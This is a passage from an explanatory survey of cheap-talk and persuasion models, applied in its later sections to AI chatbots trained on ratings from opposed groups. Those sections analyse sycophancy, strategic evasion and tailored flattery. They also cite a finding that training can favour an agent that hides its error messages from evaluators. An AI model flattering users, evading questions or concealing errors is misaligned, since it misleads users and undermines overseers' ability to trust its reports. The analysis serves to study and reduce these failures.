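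Lipnowski and Ravid call this degrading self-serving information, and prove that it works in general. A speaker can get a given payoff above her payoff from silence if and only if some way of releasing information gives her at least that payoff from every message. In the example, the least profitable honest message gives her 2, so she can get 2 by diluting the more profitable messages until they give her no more than that.

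If the governor could commit to honesty, she would get 3 or 2 with equal probability, an average of 2.5. On the graph, a speaker who can commit may use sloping lines as well as flat ones. Lipnowski and Ravid show that, with finitely many states and actions, a speaker nearly always either gets her ideal outcome from cheap talk or would gain from being able to commit.

In their own example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, only one of which is good. The think tank's payoff is 2 if the lawmaker passes the second reform, 1 if he passes the first, and 0 if he passes neither. He passes a reform only if he is at least 75 percent sure that it is good. If each reform is equally likely to be the good one, the think tank's payoff in its best equilibrium is 1, and it sometimes recommends the second reform when the first is the good one. If it could commit to telling the truth, its average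 payoff would be 1.5, and the lawmaker would always pass the good reform.

*Randomization and Efficiency under Incomplete Information* (Arieli, Babichenko and colleagues, 2026) studies a speaker who has one audience and whose payoff doesn't depend on the state. It shows that, under mild assumptions, whenever her cheap talk changes what the audience does, some other outcome would make the speaker or the audience better off and neither worse off.

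A broker who earns a fee on every trade has a V-shaped payoff, like the governor who needs only one town. In a version of Lipnowski and Ravid's model, an investor holds 0.5 units of an asset. His ideal holding is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1, and only the broker knows it. She can credibly say whether it is above or below 0.5. If the fee is 0.05 per unit, the investor buys 0.2 units if she says above and sells 0.2 if she says below, so she earns the same either way. She could not credibly recommend larger trades to some investors than to others, because she would then recommend the larger trade to everyone.

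### Giving up one point to win another

The governor with unequal weights can say nothing credible because both towns' support depends on one number, p. But Chakraborty and Harbaugh (2010) prove in *Persuasion by Cheap Talk* that a speaker with a known state-independent payoff can always influence her audience if she has information on at least two issues.

One example is a news network that knows how serious two political scandals are. Each scandal's seriousness is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. The network wants viewers to think both are as serious as possible, but for partisan reasons it cares four times as much about the first. If it just says that a scandal is serious, viewers learn nothing, because it would say so whether or not it was true.

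Suppose the network says only which of the two scandals is worse, and viewers believe it. They then estimate the severity of the worse one at 2/3 and the other at 1/3. If the network's payoff puts four times as much weight on the first scandal, calling the first one worse gives a payoff of 4 × 2/3 + 1/3 = 3, and calling the second one worse gives 4 × 1/3 + 2/3 = 2. The network would therefore always call the first one worse.

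Viewers who know the network's slant can correct for it by reading little into "the first scandal is the story" and a lot into "the second scandal is the story." The two messages give the network the same payoff if it plays up the second scandal whenever that scandal's seriousness exceeds 0.32 plus 0.36 times the seriousness of the first. Viewers then estimate the seriousness of the first and second scandals at 0.44 and 0.74 if they hear that the second is the story, and at 0.56 and 0.26 if they hear that the first is. The network gets 2.5 either way, so it has no reason to lie. Playing up the second scandal, which it cares less about, slightly lowers viewers' estimate of the first but greatly raises their estimate of the second.

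The same logic applies when the speaker wants to raise one estimate and lower another, as when a campaign wants voters to think well of its candidate and badly of her opponent. Chakraborty and Harbaugh show that the campaign can credibly praise its own candidate only if voters also come to think better of the opponent. Likewise, a credible attack on the opponent must also lower voters' opinion of the campaign's own candidate.

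A comparative statement gives each group definite news, and the news must be bad for one of them. If a candidate says that her school plans are better than her road plans, parents think better of her and commuters think worse. The statement is believable because she is willing to disappoint the commuters. It may sound like a hedge, since it offers something to each side, but a hedge such as "law and order with justice" keeps both groups hopeful and is useful only as long as neither learns which part the candidate means.

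Whether a speaker benefits from such statements depends on how many groups she needs. Chakraborty and Harbaugh consider a defense lawyer who knows how strong the prosecution's case is on two questions: whether the defendant broke the law and whether he deserves punishment. One group of jurors cares about the first question, another cares about the second, and conviction requires the votes of both groups. In their numerical example, each group votes to convict with a probability equal to its estimate of the strength of the case on its question. If the lawyer says nothing, both estimates are 1/2 and the chance of conviction is 25 percent. If she says which question the case is weaker on, the estimates become 1/3 and 2/3, and the chance falls to 22 percent.

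A prosecutor with the same information would do better to say nothing. Chakraborty and Harbaugh compare this to elections, where a candidate who needs only one of two groups gains by being informative about her plans, while one who needs both is better off babbling. The governor's choice between honesty and silence also depends on whether one group's support is enough. In the jury example, each juror learns something when the lawyer speaks, but jurors are worse off on average because the information also changes the votes of those who disagree with them.

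### When the audience is unsure of the speaker's slant

In all these equilibria, the speaker is exactly indifferent between her messages. If the governor privately favors one town even slightly, she will name that town whatever the facts are. If some governors favor Ashton and others favor Belford, the towns learn which one their governor favors but nothing about the reform.

The same problem arises for the news network, because viewers must know that it cares exactly four times as much about the first scandal as about the second. A network that cared three times as much would get 2.06 by playing up the second scandal and 1.94 by playing up the first, so it would always play up the second. A network that cared five times as much would always play up the first. If viewers can't tell how strong the slant is, they learn about the slant from the choice of story, not about how serious the scandals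 are.

Barton (2022), in *Robust Communication Between Parties with Nearly Independent Preferences*, proves that such private quirks rule out informative talk in nearly all models with finitely many states and actions, provided the quirks are unrelated to the facts. Diehl and Kuzmics (2021) had reached a similar result for Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model. Chakraborty and Harbaugh answer that talk stays informative if the speaker can be only one of a few known kinds and has information on more issues than there are kinds. It also stays informative if she is very likely to be the kind the audience expects. A viewer could therefore still learn something from a network that has one of two known slants and reports on three scandals.

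A slight preference that depends on the facts can also make a speaker credible. Suppose lying lowers the governor's payoff by 0.02 and naming her favorite town raises it by 0.01. With equal weights, she strictly prefers to tell the truth, and the towns can rely on her even if they don't know which town she likes. If lying lowered her payoff by only 0.005, she would always name her favorite. Barton finds that a small dislike of lying, or a small concern for the audience, can stabilize many equilibria when there are two states, but not always when there are more. Concern for the audience can even prevent communication. If a salesperson must let some customers make a costly mistake to be believed, she may refuse, and then the customers learn nothing.

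### When the towns can check the facts

Suppose a government study shows which town the reform favors, and the towns know that the governor has it. She can publish the study or withhold it, but she can't alter it. If she wants only Ashton's support, she will publish whenever it shows that the reform favors Ashton, so Ashton takes silence as proof that the reform doesn't. Grossman and Milgrom's argument, which also explains why the finance minister publishes her accounts, works here even though the governor doesn't care about the truth. Frechette (2017) presents laboratory experiments in which speakers gave more information when their claims were verifiable, and audiences responded more to it.

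The argument that silence signals bad news fails when the governor's payoff is the lower of the two towns' support. The argument needs a speaker who would rather reveal her facts than be mistaken for the average, as a governor with good news for Ashton did in the earlier example. In this case, publishing the study gives her a payoff of 0 whichever town it favors, and withholding it gives her 1/2 if the towns think it equally likely to favor either one. Both kinds of governor withhold it, so silence reveals nothing. The towns can't both treat silence as bad news, because they draw their conclusions from the same silence and bad news for one is good news for the other.

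*Lobbying with two audiences* (Koessler, 2008) compares public and private disclosure when a speaker can prove her claims. Koessler finds that mutual discipline cannot occur in this setting, but mutual subversion can. In mutual subversion, two audiences addressed together don't learn what each would learn if addressed alone.

A variation on the example of the boss who must promote Carla or David shows how this can happen. The boss now has the board's written decision. Keeping the employee who will be promoted is worth 1 to her, and keeping the other, who is harder to replace, is worth 3. As before, each employee stays if their chance of promotion is at least one in four.

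In private meetings, the boss shows the decision to the employee it favors, because that makes the employee stay. An employee who isn't shown the decision concludes that the other person got the job, and leaves. Both employees learn the truth, and the boss gets a payoff of 1.

At a joint meeting, the boss also gets 1 from showing her decision, but if she is silent and both employees think the odds are about even, both stay and she gets 4. The employees could be suspicious of silence, but they would have to agree on what it meant. If they took it to mean that she had chosen David, Carla would leave and David would stay. The boss would then be silent whenever she had chosen Carla, because keeping David would be worth 3 to her and showing the decision only 1. If they took silence to mean Carla, the boss would be silent whenever she had chosen David. No shared interpretation of silence would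 make her reveal her choice in both cases.

In private, Carla can assume the worst for herself and David can assume the worst for himself, even though they cannot both be right. In public they must hold the same belief, a condition that Koessler stresses. He also finds that in cases of mutual subversion the speaker is always better off in public, as the boss is here.

Mutual discipline cannot arise when the speaker can prove her claims, because neither audience needs the other's presence to believe her. A profitable firm whose word would not convince a rating agency can show it audited accounts in private. If the speaker would rather keep each audience mistaken whatever the facts are, neither would learn the truth in private, and bringing them together only strengthens her wish to hide it.

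Making facts easier to check can also make speakers vaguer. In *Public Persuasion with Endogenous Fact-Checking* (2025), a speaker chooses in advance how informative her public statements will be, and members of a large audience can verify them with some effort. Statements that shift beliefs a lot prompt checking, which reduces the speaker's gain from them. When checking becomes easier, she therefore does best to make her statements less informative. This result depends on limits to what she can credibly claim. Without those limits, easier access to outside information can lead her to be more precise.

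### Dividing the audience into groups

The governor who needs only one town is honest because each lie loses her as much support as it gains. Habu (2023), in *Essays on Strategic Communication*, asks how a politician who wants as many votes as possible can use this effect when she can choose who hears each message.

Suppose a politician's true priority is climate with probability 0.2, taxes with probability 0.6 and health with probability 0.2. One voter cares only about climate, one only about health and two only about taxes. Each votes for her if he thinks the chance that she shares his priority is at least 0.7, so before she speaks none of them will. If she spoke to each voter alone, she would tell each that she shared his priority, and none would believe her. If she spoke to all four together, she could be sure of at most one vote.

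She can get two votes by holding two meetings. At one, she tells the climate voter and a tax voter whether or not her priority is climate. If it is, the climate voter supports her. If it isn't, the tax voter puts the chance that it is taxes at 0.6/0.8 = 0.75 and supports her. Either answer gets her one vote, so she has no reason to lie. At the other meeting, she tells the health voter and the second tax voter whether or not her priority is health, with the same effect.

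Habu proves that the politician can always do best by first setting aside the voters who already support her, whom she need not tell anything. Mixing them with undecided voters can't help her, and information meant for the undecided might lose her some of her supporters' votes. How much she gains by dividing the remaining voters into groups depends on how skeptical they are. If they demand near certainty, every useful group must include someone who cares about each issue, and a single public speech does as well as any set of meetings.

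Habu finds that when voters lie on a left-right scale, the politician can always do best by grouping opposed moderates in pairs and leaving out the most extreme voters. Suppose her true position is equally likely to be anywhere from 0 to 1. Two left-wing voters support her only if their estimates of it are at most 0.2 and 0.4, respectively, and two right-wing voters only if theirs are at least 0.6 and 0.8. She can tell each pair whether her position is above or below some cutoff.

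The pair with limits of 0.2 and 0.6 can share a cutoff of 0.3. "Below" leads to an estimate of 0.15, which wins the left-wing voter, and "above" leads to 0.65, which wins the right-wing one. The pair with limits of 0.4 and 0.8 can share a cutoff of 0.7. Each pair gives her one vote, so she gets two. If she paired the two extreme voters, no cutoff would suit both, and she would get only one vote, from the moderate pair. She should therefore pair the most extreme voter on one side with the most moderate one on the other.

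This grouping helps her only because voters don't trust her. Habu shows that if they could rely on her to follow an announced rule for what she reveals, private messages would always be best for her.

### Persuading only part of an audience

A candidate who cares only about winning, not her margin, can gain credibility even when all voters want the same thing. In Salcedo's *Persuading part of an audience* (2019), voters support the candidate if they think a certain fact is more likely true than not. Suppose they initially put its probability at 0.4. Only the candidate knows whether it is true, and she can send private messages such as targeted advertisements.

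If the fact is true, the speaker tells everyone. If it is false, she tells a randomly chosen bare majority that it is true. A voter who receives the message knows it may be a lie, but he is about twice as likely to receive it if it is true. He therefore raises his estimate from 0.4 to 0.4/(0.4 + 0.6 × 0.5), or about 0.57, and votes for her. She wins in either case. This works in a large electorate whenever the voters' initial estimate is above one third.

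A speaker who needs only a fixed share of the votes has no reason to lie to more people than that. If every extra vote were worth something to her, she would send the message to everyone even when it was false, and it would carry no information. The smaller the share she needs, the more skeptical the audience can be at the start. If she has to persuade only one listener in ten, she can do so even if they all begin by giving the message a 0.1 probability of being true.

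Salcedo's voters act on their beliefs about the fact and don't consider when their own votes would be decisive. If the fact is true, everyone votes for the candidate, so no single vote decides the election. A vote is decisive only if she has told just a bare majority that the fact is true, and she does that only when it is false. A voter who cared about the result and reasoned this way would vote against her. This may partly explain why private messages have no advantage in the joint decisions that Du and colleagues study.

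Salcedo's strategy also works with opposed audiences. Suppose the reform is equally likely to favor either of two towns, and the governor needs the support of half the residents of each. A resident supports her if he thinks the chance that the reform favors his town is at least 0.6. Silence leaves that chance at 0.5, and no public statement can raise it to 0.6 in both towns, because the two towns' beliefs add up to 1. But she can privately tell everyone in the favored town, and a random half of the other town, that the reform favors their town. A resident who receives this message and interprets it correctly estimates the chance that it is true at 0.5/(0.5 + 0.25), or two thirds. She therefore wins at least half of each town whichever one the reform favors. The strategy depends on residents not comparing messages, since two neighbors who had been told different things would know that the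 reform favored the other town.

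## What do the models predict for an AI system rewarded by opposed groups?

The governor wants approval from two towns because she needs their votes. A chatbot can come to behave similarly because the company that builds it trains it to give answers that people rate highly, and those people may want to hear opposite things.

Companies usually do this by reinforcement learning from human feedback, which *Three Models of RLHF Annotation* (Coyne, 2026) divides into four steps. First, people called raters rank several answers to the same question. If several raters have judged the same answers, the company combines their judgments, for example by majority rule. It then trains a second program, the reward model, to predict how people would score any answer. Finally, it adjusts the chatbot so that answers with high predicted scores become more likely.

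*How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) gives a formula for an idealized version of the last step. Training multiplies the original probability of each answer by e^(βr), where r is the answer's reward and β is the strength of the training, then rescales the probabilities to add up to 1. If two answers are equally likely at first and one earns a reward 1 higher than the other, the probability of the higher-reward answer rises to 73 percent when β is 1 and to 95 percent when β is 3.

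| In the models | In training on ratings |
|---|---|
| Speaker | The chatbot |
| Audience | The raters, and later the users |
| State | The true answer, as far as the chatbot has it |
| Message | The answer it gives |
| Speaker's payoff | The reward, which combines the ratings of all groups |

*On the Limits of Prompt-Conditioned Language Models as General-Purpose Solvers* (Mguni, Ma and Wang, 2026) treats the user as the speaker, who knows what she wants done, and the chatbot as the audience, which has to work it out from her words. That mapping suits the study of misunderstood requests, but a model of flattery and evasion has to treat the chatbot as the speaker.

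Which models apply depends on what raters do with an answer. The election models apply when raters already have a view and score how close the answer comes to it, as voters do. The cheap-talk models apply when raters don't know the right answer and change their minds after reading the system's, like the parliament that listens to its finance minister. Coyne draws a related distinction between a company treating ratings as evidence, for instance about whether an answer is true, and giving raters the authority to decide how the system should behave. In the second case, ratings are much like votes.

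### When raters score agreement

In this illustration, which is not a published result, two equally large groups of raters hold positions -1 and +1 on a question whose true answer is 0.5. Each group's approval of an answer is 1 minus a quarter of the squared distance between the answer and the group's position. A vague answer that each group reads as its own view gets an approval of 1 minus an evasion penalty of 0.2.

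| Answer | Group at -1 | Group at +1 | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The truth, 0.5 | 0.44 | 0.94 | 0.69 | 0.44 |
| A clear answer at 0 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 | 0.75 |
| The vague answer | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 | 0.80 |

The vague answer beats the midpoint as long as the penalty is below 0.25. It earns this much only because each group misreads it, as with Humphrey's slogan. If both groups thought it equally likely to mean -1 or +1, it would earn 0.5 before any penalty and lose to both clear answers. If each group thought it 90% likely to mean its own view, it would beat the midpoint only with a penalty below 0.15. Raters may also penalize evasion more heavily than this, given that German voters rejected Tiemann's evasive party by three to one.

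If raters do punish evasion enough, the choice is between the truth and the midpoint, and the company could add a bonus for accuracy to favor the truth. If the reward is the average of the two groups' approval, the truth earns a higher reward than the midpoint when the bonus is above 0.06. If the reward is the approval of the less pleased group, the bonus has to exceed 0.31, five times as much. When the truth is at a distance t from the midpoint, the average reward requires a bonus of t²/4 and the lowest-group reward requires (t² + 2t)/4. The ratio between the two bonuses grows as the truth gets closer to the midpoint. At t = 0.1, they are 0.0025 and 0.0525.

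This bonus goes only to an exactly correct answer. A bonus that shrinks gradually as the error grows produces a compromise. If the company subtracts the squared error from the reward, the highest-scoring answer is 0.4 with the average reward and 0.2 with the lowest-group reward. Doubling or tripling the weight on accuracy moves both answers closer to 0.5, but neither reaches it.

The two rules also differ in how they respond to group size. If three quarters of the raters stand at -1, the answer with the highest average approval is -0.5, and the truth needs a bonus of 0.25 to beat it. If three quarters stand at +1, the answer with the highest average approval happens to be the truth. The lowest-group rule favors 0 in both cases. *MaxMin-RLHF* (2024) proposed this rule for that reason. It proves that a single reward cannot align a language model with groups whose preferences differ, and argues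 that such a reward favors the majority. *SharedRep-RLHF* (Mukherjee, Bullo and Gündüz, 2025) reports that MaxMin-RLHF performs poorly when the least satisfied group is a minority, and proposes learning what the groups have in common instead of a separate reward for each group.

Most training starts from rankings instead of scores. According to *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025), standard methods in effect combine rankings by the Borda count, which gives an answer one point for each answer a rater ranks below it. In the illustration, the group at -1 ranks the vague answer first, the midpoint second and the truth last. The group at +1 ranks the truth first, the vague answer second and the midpoint last. The vague answer gets 3 points, the truth 2 and the midpoint 1. The truth now beats the midpoint without any bonus, because a ranking doesn't show how much the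 group at -1 dislikes the truth.

The Borda count also gives raters a reason to misreport. If the group at +1 moves the vague answer to last place, all three answers tie at 2 points. A random choice among them would give that group an approval of 0.83 on average, compared with 0.80 from the vague answer.

Some real reward rules resemble the lowest-group rule. On the social network X, users write notes that correct misleading posts, and the Community Notes system counts a note as helpful only if raters with different viewpoints say it is. *AI Fact-Checking in the Wild* (2026) calls this principle "bridging" and finds that notes written by language models got better ratings across the political spectrum than notes by people. *Scaling Human Judgment in Community Notes with LLMs* (2025) proposes training a language model with a reward model that predicts how various kinds of users would rate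 a note. The main reward would be the note's predicted ability to bridge their divisions.

In the illustration, a reward of this kind favors the midpoint over the truth by a wide margin. But the illustration leaves out that a note can cite evidence that persuades both sides. Bridging also needs raters from both sides. *Two Fault Lines* (2026) points out that a small language community may never supply them, and then the system can't publish the note.

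*Reducing Political Manipulation with Consistency Training* (2026) describes a reward that discourages evasion. An AI judge scores an answer's slant from 1 to 5, where 3 means balanced. A balanced answer earns 4 points, a slight slant earns 2 and a strong slant 1. A separate score for helpfulness adds 0, 1 or 3 points. If the two scores are added, a balanced but useless answer earns 4 points, while a helpful answer with a slight slant earns 5. Evasion then loses 3 of a possible 7 points, or about 0.43 of the total, which is more than the 0.25 at which it stops being worthwhile in the illustration. But an answer can be balanced, helpful in tone and still wrong, so accuracy needs a separate reward.

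### When raters learn from the answer

Now suppose a chatbot has reliable data on whether a city's rent cap reduced the number of homes for rent, but its raters don't know. Supporters of the cap hope it didn't, and opponents hope it did. Each group's approval equals the probability it assigns, after reading the answer, to its own side being right. Beforehand, both groups consider the two possibilities equally likely.

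The payoffs are the same as those of the governor with two towns, so a reward that averages two equal groups leaves the chatbot indifferent between answers. With unequal weights, the chatbot sides with the group that counts for more. A reward equal to the lowest group's approval favors pooling most strongly, because an evasive answer earns 0.5 and a clear one earns 0. An average reward also favors pooling if unsure raters give more than half of their full approval.

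This changes if the system is also rewarded for accuracy. Suppose the company later checks the answers and adds a bonus for each correct one, but none for evasive ones. The table shows how large the bonus must be for telling the truth to earn the highest reward whatever the facts are, if raters believe any clear answer.

| Reward | Bonus needed |
|---|---|
| Average of two equal groups | Anything above 0 |
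| Average with weights of 0.6 and 0.4 | Above 0.2 |
| Lowest group | Above 0.5 |
| Each user's approval of a separate, tailored answer | Above 1 |

When a chatbot gives one answer to two equal groups, the result is mutual discipline. Suppose the bonus for telling the truth is 0.1. A chatbot that spoke only to the cap's supporters would earn 1 by telling them what they hope for and 0.1 by telling them an unwelcome truth, so it would lie. It would lie to the opponents alone for the same reason. But a single answer to both groups pleases one as much as it disappoints the other, so the incentives to lie cancel and even a small bonus is enough to make the chatbot tell the truth.

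The bonus makes the chatbot's stakes depend on the facts, unlike a pure vote-seeker's. The thresholds in the table are inferred from Farrell and Gibbons's conditions for honesty and are not a published result about AI.

The bonus works less well under the lowest-group rule because a correct answer still leaves one group with an approval of 0. The chatbot would gain nothing by lying, but it would gain by saying "studies disagree" unless the bonus exceeded 0.5. If the reward made the chatbot want one group to believe a figure slightly above the true one and the other a figure slightly below it, the two incentives would cancel, as they did for the minister with a lenient and a strict region.

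### Two chatbots and one judge

*Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* (Hörner and Onuchic, 2026) applies cheap talk directly to training on human comparisons. In the model, a rater sees answers from two chatbots and chooses one. One chatbot has the source or tool needed to answer the question, and the other can only invent something plausible. Each is rewarded only for being chosen. The rater wants to choose the informed one but has only a rough idea of the answer.

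The true answer is equally likely to lie anywhere between -1 and +1, and the rater knows it to within some margin of error. She can tell which chatbot is informed if only one answer falls within that margin, but not if both do. If she then tossed a coin, the uninformed chatbot would give answers near the middle, because these most often look plausible. Hörner and Onuchic interpret this as a form of sycophancy, the tendency to say what the listener already believes.

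The rater can prevent it by favoring the more unusual of two plausible answers. She loses nothing by doing this because she has no better way to choose. In the resulting equilibrium, the informed chatbot tells the truth and the uninformed one spreads its guesses evenly over the range. With a margin of 0.5, the rater identifies the informed chatbot with certainty 58 percent of the time and chooses it 79 percent of the time. No other way of organizing the debate would do better, even if she could commit to a reward rule in advance.

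A lone speaker who wants only approval can often say nothing credible. In Hörner and Onuchic's model, the informed chatbot also wants only to be chosen, but it is honest because it has a rival and the rater has some knowledge of her own. This result does not automatically extend to opposed groups, because the model allows for several raters who differ in how much they know about the answer, but all of them want to find the informed chatbot.

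If raters instead broke ties in favor of the answer closer to their own side, the uninformed chatbot would gain by moving its guesses toward the larger side. This is an inference from their model, and the effects of two equally large sides might cancel. Uninformed chatbots give safer and more sycophantic answers even to raters who only want the truth, when correct answers cluster near the middle or when raters already trust one chatbot more than the other.

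### One answer for everyone or one for each user

The examples with a single answer assume that both groups rate the same text. In practice, a chatbot talks to each user separately and can often tell from the question what the user believes. In the agreement illustration, it could tell one user -1 and another +1. Each answer would earn an approval of 1 with no penalty for evasion, while the truth would earn 0.44 from the first user and 0.94 from the second. Goltsman and Pavlov describe a public message as a way for a speaker to commit to not telling each audience a different lie, a commitment that a chatbot does not make in private conversations.

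Shapira and colleagues show how training can produce this kind of flattery. Weak training makes agreement with a false belief more common exactly when agreeing answers get higher rewards on average than correcting ones. Strong training can also amplify a few agreeing answers with extremely high rewards. Raters may prefer an answer that supports the user whatever the user thinks, so the reward model can learn to reward agreement with either side of an issue, even from data that covers both sides equally. In tests with public reward models, agreeing answers got higher average rewards on roughly 30 to 40 percent of questions that contained a false belief.

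How common flattery becomes depends on how common it was before training. Suppose a chatbot agrees with a false belief 20 percent of the time, agreeing answers get a reward 1 higher than correcting ones, and β is 2. Training then raises the rate of agreement to 65 percent, but if the rate started at 1 percent, it rises only to 7 percent. The same reward therefore produces less flattery in a chatbot that is sure of the facts.

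One remedy is to let both groups rate every answer, whoever asked the question. If raters score answers by how well they agree with their own views, the answer -1 earns 1 from one group and 0 from the other, for an average of 0.5, less than the 0.69 for the truth. This in effect makes the private conversation public. The remedy is an inference, but Shapira and colleagues make a related conjecture that training produces more flattery when the people who write the questions also rate the answers. The remedy fails if raters reward an answer for being kind to the user even when they disagree with it.

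Shapira and colleagues also derive the smallest change to the reward that keeps training from increasing flattery, which is to subtract a penalty from answers that agree with a false belief. In the example with a 20 percent rate, a penalty of 1 keeps the rate unchanged. To apply the penalty, the company needs a program that detects agreement, and they note that neutrality is hard to distinguish from soft endorsement.

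In the agreement illustration, the penalty could therefore lead the system to evade instead of flatter. For a user at -1, the truth gets a reward of 0.44 and the vague answer 0.80, so the vague answer has the highest reward once the penalty exceeds 0.2. To prevent this, the penalty for evasion has to rise as well.

Companies can choose among these arrangements. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2026), a statistical review, leaves open whether training should aim at average utility, a subgroup's utility, a separate utility for each person, or a combined score robust to disagreement. In terms of the models, a separate reward for each person leads to tailored answers and the risk of flattery, while a robust score that protects the worst-off group leads toward the midpoint or evasion.

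### How good is the analogy?

*Alignment Without Understanding* (2025) contrasts human flattery, which is usually deliberate, with AI sycophancy, which results from training data and objectives. The formal models require only a tendency toward higher reward, not intentions, and training gradually supplies that tendency. Suppose the truth at 0.5 and the midpoint are equally likely before training. If β is 1, the midpoint's share rises to 52 percent with the average reward and 58 percent with the lowest-group reward. If β is 10, the shares are 65 and 96 percent. An equilibrium model would predict 100 percent in every case. The predicted shift is therefore weaker when training is light or the difference in reward is small, but its direction is the same.

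A chatbot answers according to a fixed program, which resembles a commitment to a rule. A governor who could commit would not always face the limits of cheap talk. If her two towns had weights of 0.6 and 0.4, honesty would earn her 0.6 half the time and 0.4 half the time, the same average as silence, so she could commit to honesty without lowering her average payoff. If only the less supportive town counted, she would still commit to silence. Treating training as commitment therefore weakens the prediction of empty talk when groups have unequal weights, but not when only the least supportive group counts.

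Commitment need not lead to honesty either. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (Garrido-Merchán, 2026) uses a standard example in which 30 percent of defendants are guilty and a judge convicts if guilt is at least as likely as innocence. If the prosecutor commits to a fully accurate investigation, the judge convicts 30 percent of defendants. If the prosecutor instead commits to an investigation that also reports three in seven innocent defendants as guilty, the judge convicts 60 percent. Garrido-Merchán concludes that a system optimized to bring about a particular decision would prefer a noisy report to an honest one if it could commit.

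Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, consider cheap talk the better model, because a chatbot speaks after it has seen the relevant information and can't commit to a rule that outsiders verify. (The chatbots they tested nevertheless revealed far more than a cheap-talk equilibrium allows.)

The way companies train chatbots also resembles cheap talk more than commitment. *Explaining and Preventing Alignment Collapse in Iterative RLHF* (2026) treats repeated training as a game in which the chatbot's behavior changes first and the reward model then learns from it. Standard training ignores this reaction and maximizes only the current reward, much as a speaker in a cheap-talk model chooses the most rewarding message given how the audience already interprets it. A speaker who commits to a rule takes the audience's reaction into account. If this comparison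 holds, standard training strengthens the prediction that self-serving messages will lose their meaning.

Talk becomes empty only if listeners ask why the speaker chose those words, and raters may not. *Cheap Talk Stabilizes Strategic Interaction in LLM Agents* (2026) cites some experiments in which people gave biased messages too much weight and others in which they discounted them too much. If raters are too trusting, the prediction of vagueness in the agreement illustration becomes stronger, because the vague answer is rewarded there only when each group misreads it. In the rent cap example, the prediction that talk will be empty becomes weaker, but the result is worse, because a chatbot that always sides with the larger group would mislead people instead of being ignored.

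Making evaluators more skeptical may not solve the problem. In examples from *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024), human evaluators see only a log of what an AI agent did on a computer. If the evaluators are too trusting, training favors an agent that hides its error messages. If they are too skeptical, training favors an agent that fills the log with proof of its success, even though they would rather not read it.

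The models predict less vagueness when answers can be checked. Voters can't verify a promise before the election, but a program can test whether code runs or a proof is valid, and a reward based on such tests works like a large accuracy bonus. Evasion is harder to discourage, because raters often can't tell whether a chatbot knows the answer. Like a parliament that doesn't know whether a minister has finished the accounts, they can't treat silence as proof of bad news.

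Raters who see only a chatbot's words also can't check what it says about its own work. *The Compliance Gap* (Shin, 2026) reports a test in which nine people who read only the text of AI systems' responses failed to identify any of the 15 sessions in which a system had followed instructions about how to do the task, although the record of the systems' actions showed that it had.

The models predict vagueness most strongly on questions of value, such as whether abortion should be legal. Answers to these questions can't be checked for accuracy, so no accuracy bonus can offset the pull toward the midpoint or evasion. But these questions also have no counterpart to the true answer at 0.5, so it is less clear that users lose anything when a chatbot sets out both views and declines to choose.

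## Do language models and learning algorithms behave like the speakers in the models?

The most direct test puts language models in the finance minister's position. Hasani Balyani and colleagues had eight models, including GPT-4o, GPT-5.5, Claude Sonnet 5 and Gemini 3.5 Flash, send nearly 40,000 messages in a version of Crawford and Sobel's game. In this version, the audience wanted an action equal to the state, while the model's instructions rewarded an action higher than the state by a fixed bias.

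The table shows how much information the messages carried, on a scale from 0 (they reveal nothing about the state) to 1 (they always reveal which of 20 equal ranges contains the state). The averages leave out Llama 3.3, which often failed to answer in the required format.

| Bias | Ranges in the most informative equilibrium | Information predicted | Information passed on |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Exact figure | 1.00 | 1.00 |
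| 0.01 | 7 | 0.53 | 0.96 |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.33 | 0.91 |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.22 | 0.85 |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.18 | 0.82 |

The language models passed on less information as the bias grew, as the theory predicts, but always far more than the equilibrium allows. Telling them to be honest or to maximize their payoff made almost no difference. Human speakers in laboratory games also tend to reveal more than predicted.

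Informative messages were not always truthful, however. The models typically reported the state plus their own bias, so a model with a bias of 0.12 would typically report a state of 0.50 as 0.62. An audience that took this figure literally would do exactly what the speaker wanted, but one that knew the habit could subtract the 0.12. The audience in this test was a statistical program fitted to the models' own messages, so it made that correction.

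A speaker does worse by being vague with such an audience. At a bias of 0.12, the average loss is about 0.014 for a speaker whose message reveals the state and about 0.050 for one who uses the two equilibrium ranges. The models also had no chance to respond to the audience's correction, so the spiral that makes the minister's exact figures meaningless could not begin.

When the prompt told the models how many ranges to use, Gemini 3.5 Flash named an equilibrium range in 84 to 99 percent of its messages, and GPT-5.5 did in 65 to 80 percent. The four older models, which don't reason at length before answering, almost never did. When the prompt gave an impossible number of ranges, only Gemini 3.5 Flash regularly replaced it with the right one, in 9 to 35 percent of messages, so GPT-5.5 may have been reproducing a known formula. Without a hint, no model used the equilibrium ranges. Hasani Balyani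 and colleagues conclude that the stronger models can be strategically vague but aren't inclined to be. They add that their test doesn't show what the models would do if they gained from being vague.

### What learning from reward does to a speaker

Unlike those models, which were not trained on the game's payoffs, the simple algorithm in *The Algorithmic Advantage* (Calvano, Possnig and Tolvanen, 2026) learns to communicate only from its rewards. For each state, it keeps an estimate of what each message earns, usually sends the messages with the highest estimates, and occasionally sends one at random. The audience is rational and always knows the algorithm's current strategy.

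Suppose both sides want the same action and the algorithm starts out babbling. By chance, its estimate of the reward for one message rises slightly when the state is 0.9, so it sends that message a little more often in that state. The audience then responds to the message with a slightly higher action. Sending it now earns the algorithm more when the state is 0.9 and less when it is 0.1, so the difference grows until the message means "high".

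Calvano and colleagues prove that when interests are aligned and learning settles on one way of communicating, the messages must be highly informative. With 21 possible states, the two sides get at least 98 percent of what full information would add to their payoffs. In 1,000 simulated runs that started from babbling, they got between 98.0 and 99.5 percent.

The algorithm did not end up revealing everything, even when it started out doing so. Because it sometimes sends random messages, the audience responds to an extreme message with an action closer to the middle. The algorithm then learns to exaggerate, and the extreme states end up sharing messages.

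The result is different when the algorithm is rewarded for a higher action than the audience prefers. Calvano and colleagues prove that no equilibrium is stable in this case if the bias is more than half the gap between neighboring states. In their simulations, the algorithm learned to use one message for all the highest states. In lower states, it kept switching to the messages used for slightly higher states, and the audience kept correcting for this, so the meanings of the messages kept shifting. At any moment, however, most of these messages still revealed a lot about the state. Both sides did better on average than in the best equilibrium.

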